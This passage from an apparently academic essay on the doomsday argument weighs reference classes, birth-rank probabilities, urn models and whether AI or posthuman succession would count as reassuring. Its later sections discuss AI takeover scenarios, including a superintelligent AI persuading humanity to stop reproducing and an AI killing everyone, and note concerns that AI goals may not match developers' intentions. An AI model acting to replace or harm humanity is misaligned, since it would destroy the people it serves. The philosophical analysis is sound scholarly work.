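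Excluding most later humans has nearly the same effect. In Bostrom's example, the probability that there will be 200 billion humans in total, rather than 200 trillion, rose from 5% to about 98%. If the reference class instead includes all of the first 200 billion humans but only one in a thousand of those born later, a total of 200 trillion humans would put only about 400 billion in the class. The probability of the smaller total then rises only to about 10%.

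The posthuman reply therefore needs a reference class that contains most later humans but few posthumans. Both groups know they were born late, so that knowledge cannot separate them. A deep difference between human and posthuman minds could, if later humans remain much more like us than posthumans are. Bostrom's theory allows the boundary to be drawn there, but it equally allows someone to include posthumans in the class and conclude that there will probably not be many of them.

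### Is dependence on the class a flaw?

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal calls the doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. He rejects Bostrom's comparison of this choice to the choice of a prior. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas choosing a class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not change our beliefs about facts. In the earlier example of three futures, two people who agreed on every fact could put the probability of succession at 50% or 0.1%, depending only on whether they counted successors.

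Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that this dependence on the reference class is not a problem, because different classes give estimates of different totals. He was born at about 56° north and imagines knowing nothing about the world beyond that latitude. The number of people born south of him is a reasonable guide to the number born north of him, whether he counts Scots, Europeans or everyone on Earth. The estimate goes wrong only if he picks a landmark because it is close, such as the Mediterranean, and concludes from the few people between it and him that few live further north. He thinks people make the same mistake when they count births since the invention of nuclear weapons and predict an imminent end. Recent landmarks are easy to find, but we can't yet use future ones that we narrowly miss, such as the arrival of strong AI.

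This lets him answer some of Bostrom's examples, since the discovery of DNA's structure is also a recent landmark. But it does not help the posthuman reply. If every class chosen without bias is legitimate, so is the class of humans and their successors, and our place in that class is evidence against a large posthuman population. Simpson says his forecast of future observers on Earth need not be limited to *Homo sapiens*. With 100 billion births so far, his formula gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 that at least 200 trillion more observers will follow.

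### When AIs apply the argument to themselves

If humans can leave AIs out of their reference class, AIs can presumably leave humans out of theirs. Suppose that 200 billion humans will live whatever happens, and that the total number of AIs will be either 10 million or 10 billion, with equal prior probability. A human and the millionth AI share all their information. The human counts only humans, whose number is the same in both cases, and so still gives each AI total a probability of 50%. The AI counts only AIs. Its rank is a thousand times more probable if there will be 10 million AIs than if there will be 10 billion, so it gives the smaller total a probability of 99.9%.

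Neither has information that the other lacks. If both count humans and AIs together, both assign a probability of about 51% to the smaller total, because 10 billion AIs would add little to a class of 200 billion humans.

Neal proves a more general result about two types of observer, some of whom have a companion of the other type. Companions generally reach different conclusions from the same evidence if each uses a reference class containing only its own type, but they agree if they use a class containing both. He takes the disagreement as a reason to question their reasoning, and infers that anyone who accepts SSA without SIA must share a class with their companions. He admits that this makes the argument less arbitrary but also harder to apply, because you need to know everyone you ought to agree with. Under SIA, or his own method, companions agree without having to share a class.

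Neal's requirement is a stronger reason to count AIs than any of the five criteria, though he does not discuss AIs here. If humans must share a class with the AIs they live alongside, and those AIs must share one with later AIs, then they all belong to one class. The same reasoning would put posthumans in our class if the change were gradual enough for each generation to know the next. It would not include successors who appeared only after the last human had died, and it might not include unconscious AIs. An unconscious AI could do the same calculation, but if it has no point of view, the human may not need to agree with it about its position.

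## How soon succession would come and whether it would be a reprieve

In *The End of the World*, Leslie played down the choice of reference class because he doubted that the next few centuries would produce machines that people would call human. Those centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, so the argument could still serve as a warning about them. If he was right about the machines, an early end to the human series would almost certainly mean extinction.

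Bostrom answered in *The Doomsday Argument* that many people who had thought seriously about machine intelligence, including Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century. He added that even if such machines were a long way off, the difficulty of choosing a reference class might be a sign that the argument itself is flawed.

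The first answer doesn't quite address Leslie's claim, which was about what people would call human, not what machines could do. He knew that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans within the coming century, and reported this in *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published a month before his book. But machines could replace us even if nobody called them human, and a small human total would then not have to mean extinction. So Bostrom's point is enough to show that the choice of reference class could matter within a few centuries.

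Some forecasts are now much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are roughly right, AIs capable of succeeding us could exist within years. But they are forecasting what AI will be able to do, not whether AIs will take our place or human births will stop. Their forecast rests mainly on an estimate of how fast AI is progressing at one company, Anthropic, not on anyone's birth rank.

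### From births to years

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives a 2026 population of 8.3 billion and 16 births per thousand people, or about 133 million births a year. Our World in Data's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) gives a similar figure of 132 million. At that rate, total births would reach about 117.6 billion by the end of 2026.

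Bostrom's smaller total of 200 billion, which he chose only as an illustration, would leave about 82 billion births to come. At the present rate, they would take about 620 years. The 100 billion future births that Carter expects would take about 750 years.

The count of past births is uncertain. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes 80 births a year per thousand people until the year 1, because life expectancy was probably about ten years. Nearly half of its total falls in that period, for which there are almost no data. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two methods to older figures that begin in 50,000 BCE, and gets about 93 billion with one and more than 140 billion with the other. If the number of past births is in that range, humanity would reach 200 billion births in roughly 450 to 800 years at the present rate.

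Future birth rates make a bigger difference. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that if fertility stayed below the level needed to replace each generation, the total number of births would never exceed about 150 billion. Humanity would then never reach 200 billion. In their recovery scenarios, the population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility started returning to replacement level in 2125, but could settle at as little as 2 billion if the return started in 2175. They assume that people will eventually live to 100 on average, so 8 billion people would have about 80 million births a year and 2 billion people about 20 million. The 200-billionth birth would be roughly a thousand years away in the first case and more than three thousand in the second.

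Spears and colleagues present these as conditional scenarios, not predictions. Still, the scenarios show that the human total could stay small without a catastrophe or a successor.

### Why birth rank is weak evidence about this decade

Suppose the human series ends within ten years, after about 119 billion births. Under SSA with the narrow class, your birth rank would then have a probability of 1 in 119 billion, compared with 1 in 200 billion if the series lasts about six more centuries. The first probability is only 1.7 times the second, so someone who gave a 1% prior to an end within ten years and 99% to a total of 200 billion births would raise the 1% to about 1.7%.

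The argument has more effect if a vast human future is also possible. With priors of 1% for an end within ten years, 9% for a total of 200 billion births and 90% for a total of 200 trillion, the posteriors are about 16%, 84% and 1%. The probability of an end within ten years rises sharply, but only because nearly all the probability of the vast future moves to the two smaller totals. An end within ten years is still only about a fifth as likely as one after 200 billion births. With the narrow class, the increase is divided between extinction and succession in proportion to their priors. Anyone who thinks succession is more likely this decade than centuries from now therefore needs other evidence, such as evidence about AI.

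In his 1996 article, Leslie wrote that the argument had led him to raise his estimate of the risk of human extinction within 500 years from about 5% to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 13, the shift SSA gives if the longer future contains 13 times as many people as the shorter one.

Changing the class can give a much earlier date. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin applies Gott's method to several classes and calculates the date by which each has a 95% probability of having ended. For *Homo sapiens*, based on the age of the species, that date is about four million years from now. For people who know about the doomsday argument, it is in the 24th century, with an even chance that the class will end by 2036.

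But the argument predicts only the end of whichever class you choose. Turchin points out that the class of people who know about the doomsday argument could end because people lose interest in it. He found that internet searches for it roughly halved between 2008 and 2017, though scholars kept mentioning it more often. Similarly, he notes that humans might give way to cyborgs or biological descendants, or merge into a single superintelligent mind. The date of 2036 is therefore not a date for succession, and it comes from Gott's method, which ignores priors.

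### Franceschi's four cases

Franceschi combines two urn models to get the figure of three quarters for the reassuring outcomes. The first is a version of Bostrom's urns, in which a coin toss decides whether the urn holds 10 or 1,000 balls. Drawing ball number 5 raises the probability that the urn holds 10 balls from 50% to 99%.

In a second version, the urn holds ten balls when you draw, whichever way the coin landed. If it landed heads, someone adds another 990 afterwards. You are equally likely to draw number 5 either way, so the probability of heads stays at 50%. This version represents William Eckhardt's objection to the doomsday argument. He asked how a random selection could give the right weight to people who have not been born. Leslie accepted that the argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic and nothing has yet settled how many people there will be, though Bostrom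 disagreed. Franceschi finds no objective reason to prefer either urn as a model of our situation, so he gives each a probability of one half.

He then colours the balls red for our subspecies and green for its successor. Any green balls go in after the draw, which gives four cases:

| When the red balls go in | Green balls | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before the draw | None | Our subspecies ends early, with no successor | 1/4 |
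| All before the draw | Added later | Our subspecies ends early, and a successor follows | 1/4 |
| Some after the draw | None | Our subspecies survives | 1/4 |
| Some after the draw | Added later | Our subspecies and a successor both survive | 1/4 |

The three-quarters figure comes only from splitting the probability equally at each step, so it would be the same if you had drawn ball 2 or ball 9. Other priors give other answers. If a successor has only a one in ten chance of appearing, the probability of the first case, the frightening one, is 45% instead of 25%. If the chance is nine in ten, it falls to 5%.

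He also treats the failure of the doomsday argument as if it guaranteed survival. If the second urn is the right model, your draw doesn't change the probabilities, but in his example a fair coin still decides whether more red balls are added. Our subspecies would end early with a probability of 99% on the first model and 50% on the second, or about 75% if the two models are equally likely. If a successor appears in half of those cases, the probability of an early end without one is about 37%.

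The second case in the table has a different problem. High-numbered red balls and green balls both stand for people who have not been born, yet Franceschi adds the red ones before the draw and the green ones after it. He shows that this combination is possible but doesn't explain why our birth rank would be evidence about later humans and not about their successors. The posthuman reply relies on the same asymmetry, since it includes later humans in the reference class but not posthumans.

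### Whether succession would be good news

Franceschi calls the second case reassuring because something more advanced survives us. Leslie's 1996 article instead lists replacement by computers among the dangers to humanity, along with nuclear war, engineered diseases and the loss of the ozone layer. He reported that several AI researchers had suggested that it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since they could be smarter, happier and longer-lived, and that at least one was working towards this. Leslie suspected that this was bad philosophy, since he thought it far from clear that computers would ever be conscious, and without consciousness they would not have lives worth living.

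If the reference class includes only conscious beings, our birth rank is no evidence against unconscious successors, the kind that Leslie had most reason to fear.

In his August 1998 reply to Hanson, Bostrom warned that the metamorphosis reading, in which posthumans succeed humans, was a problem for anyone hoping to survive personally into the posthuman world.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and distinguishes three main positions:

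- Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short.
- Further-loss views also count what is missing afterwards, such as future happiness, art, science or the posthuman lives that transhumanists hope for.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of their supporters reject killing as a way to get there.

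These positions lead to different verdicts on succession, depending on how it happens. If the change were gradual, each generation might differ only slightly from its parents and nobody would have to die early, so an equivalence theorist would have nothing to object to. Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, imagines a superintelligent AI persuading everyone to stop having children, so that our species disappears over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably not object to this voluntary replacement either, if the AI used good arguments and no coercion. Further-loss theorists would still think it a disaster if nothing of value came afterwards. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

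If an AI killed everyone, nearly all supporters of the three positions would agree that the killing was terrible, but they would disagree about how much worse, or better, the world was afterwards. Many further-loss theorists would consider the deaths of billions of people a smaller loss than the absence of future generations. They might think that AI successors with good lives would make up for much of that larger loss, but that unconscious successors would make up for none of it.

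With the narrow reference class, you can't tell from your birth rank whether succession would happen through gradual change, voluntary replacement or an AI killing humans, so evidence about which is likely has to come from elsewhere. For example, Lifland and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on track to make sure that an AI capable of replacing their researchers has the goals the companies intend.

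Whether an AI takeover counts as human extinction depends on what "human" means. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. By definitions like these, humanity might survive even if an AI killed every member of *Homo sapiens*. Someone who finds the posthuman reply comforting is likely to favour a broad definition, because they care about what happens to our successors. But the reply works only if they leave those successors out of the reference class. These positions are consistent, since a being can matter morally without belonging to the group from which you should consider yourself a random sample. But valuing posthumans or AIs as our heirs is then no reason to exclude them from the reference class.
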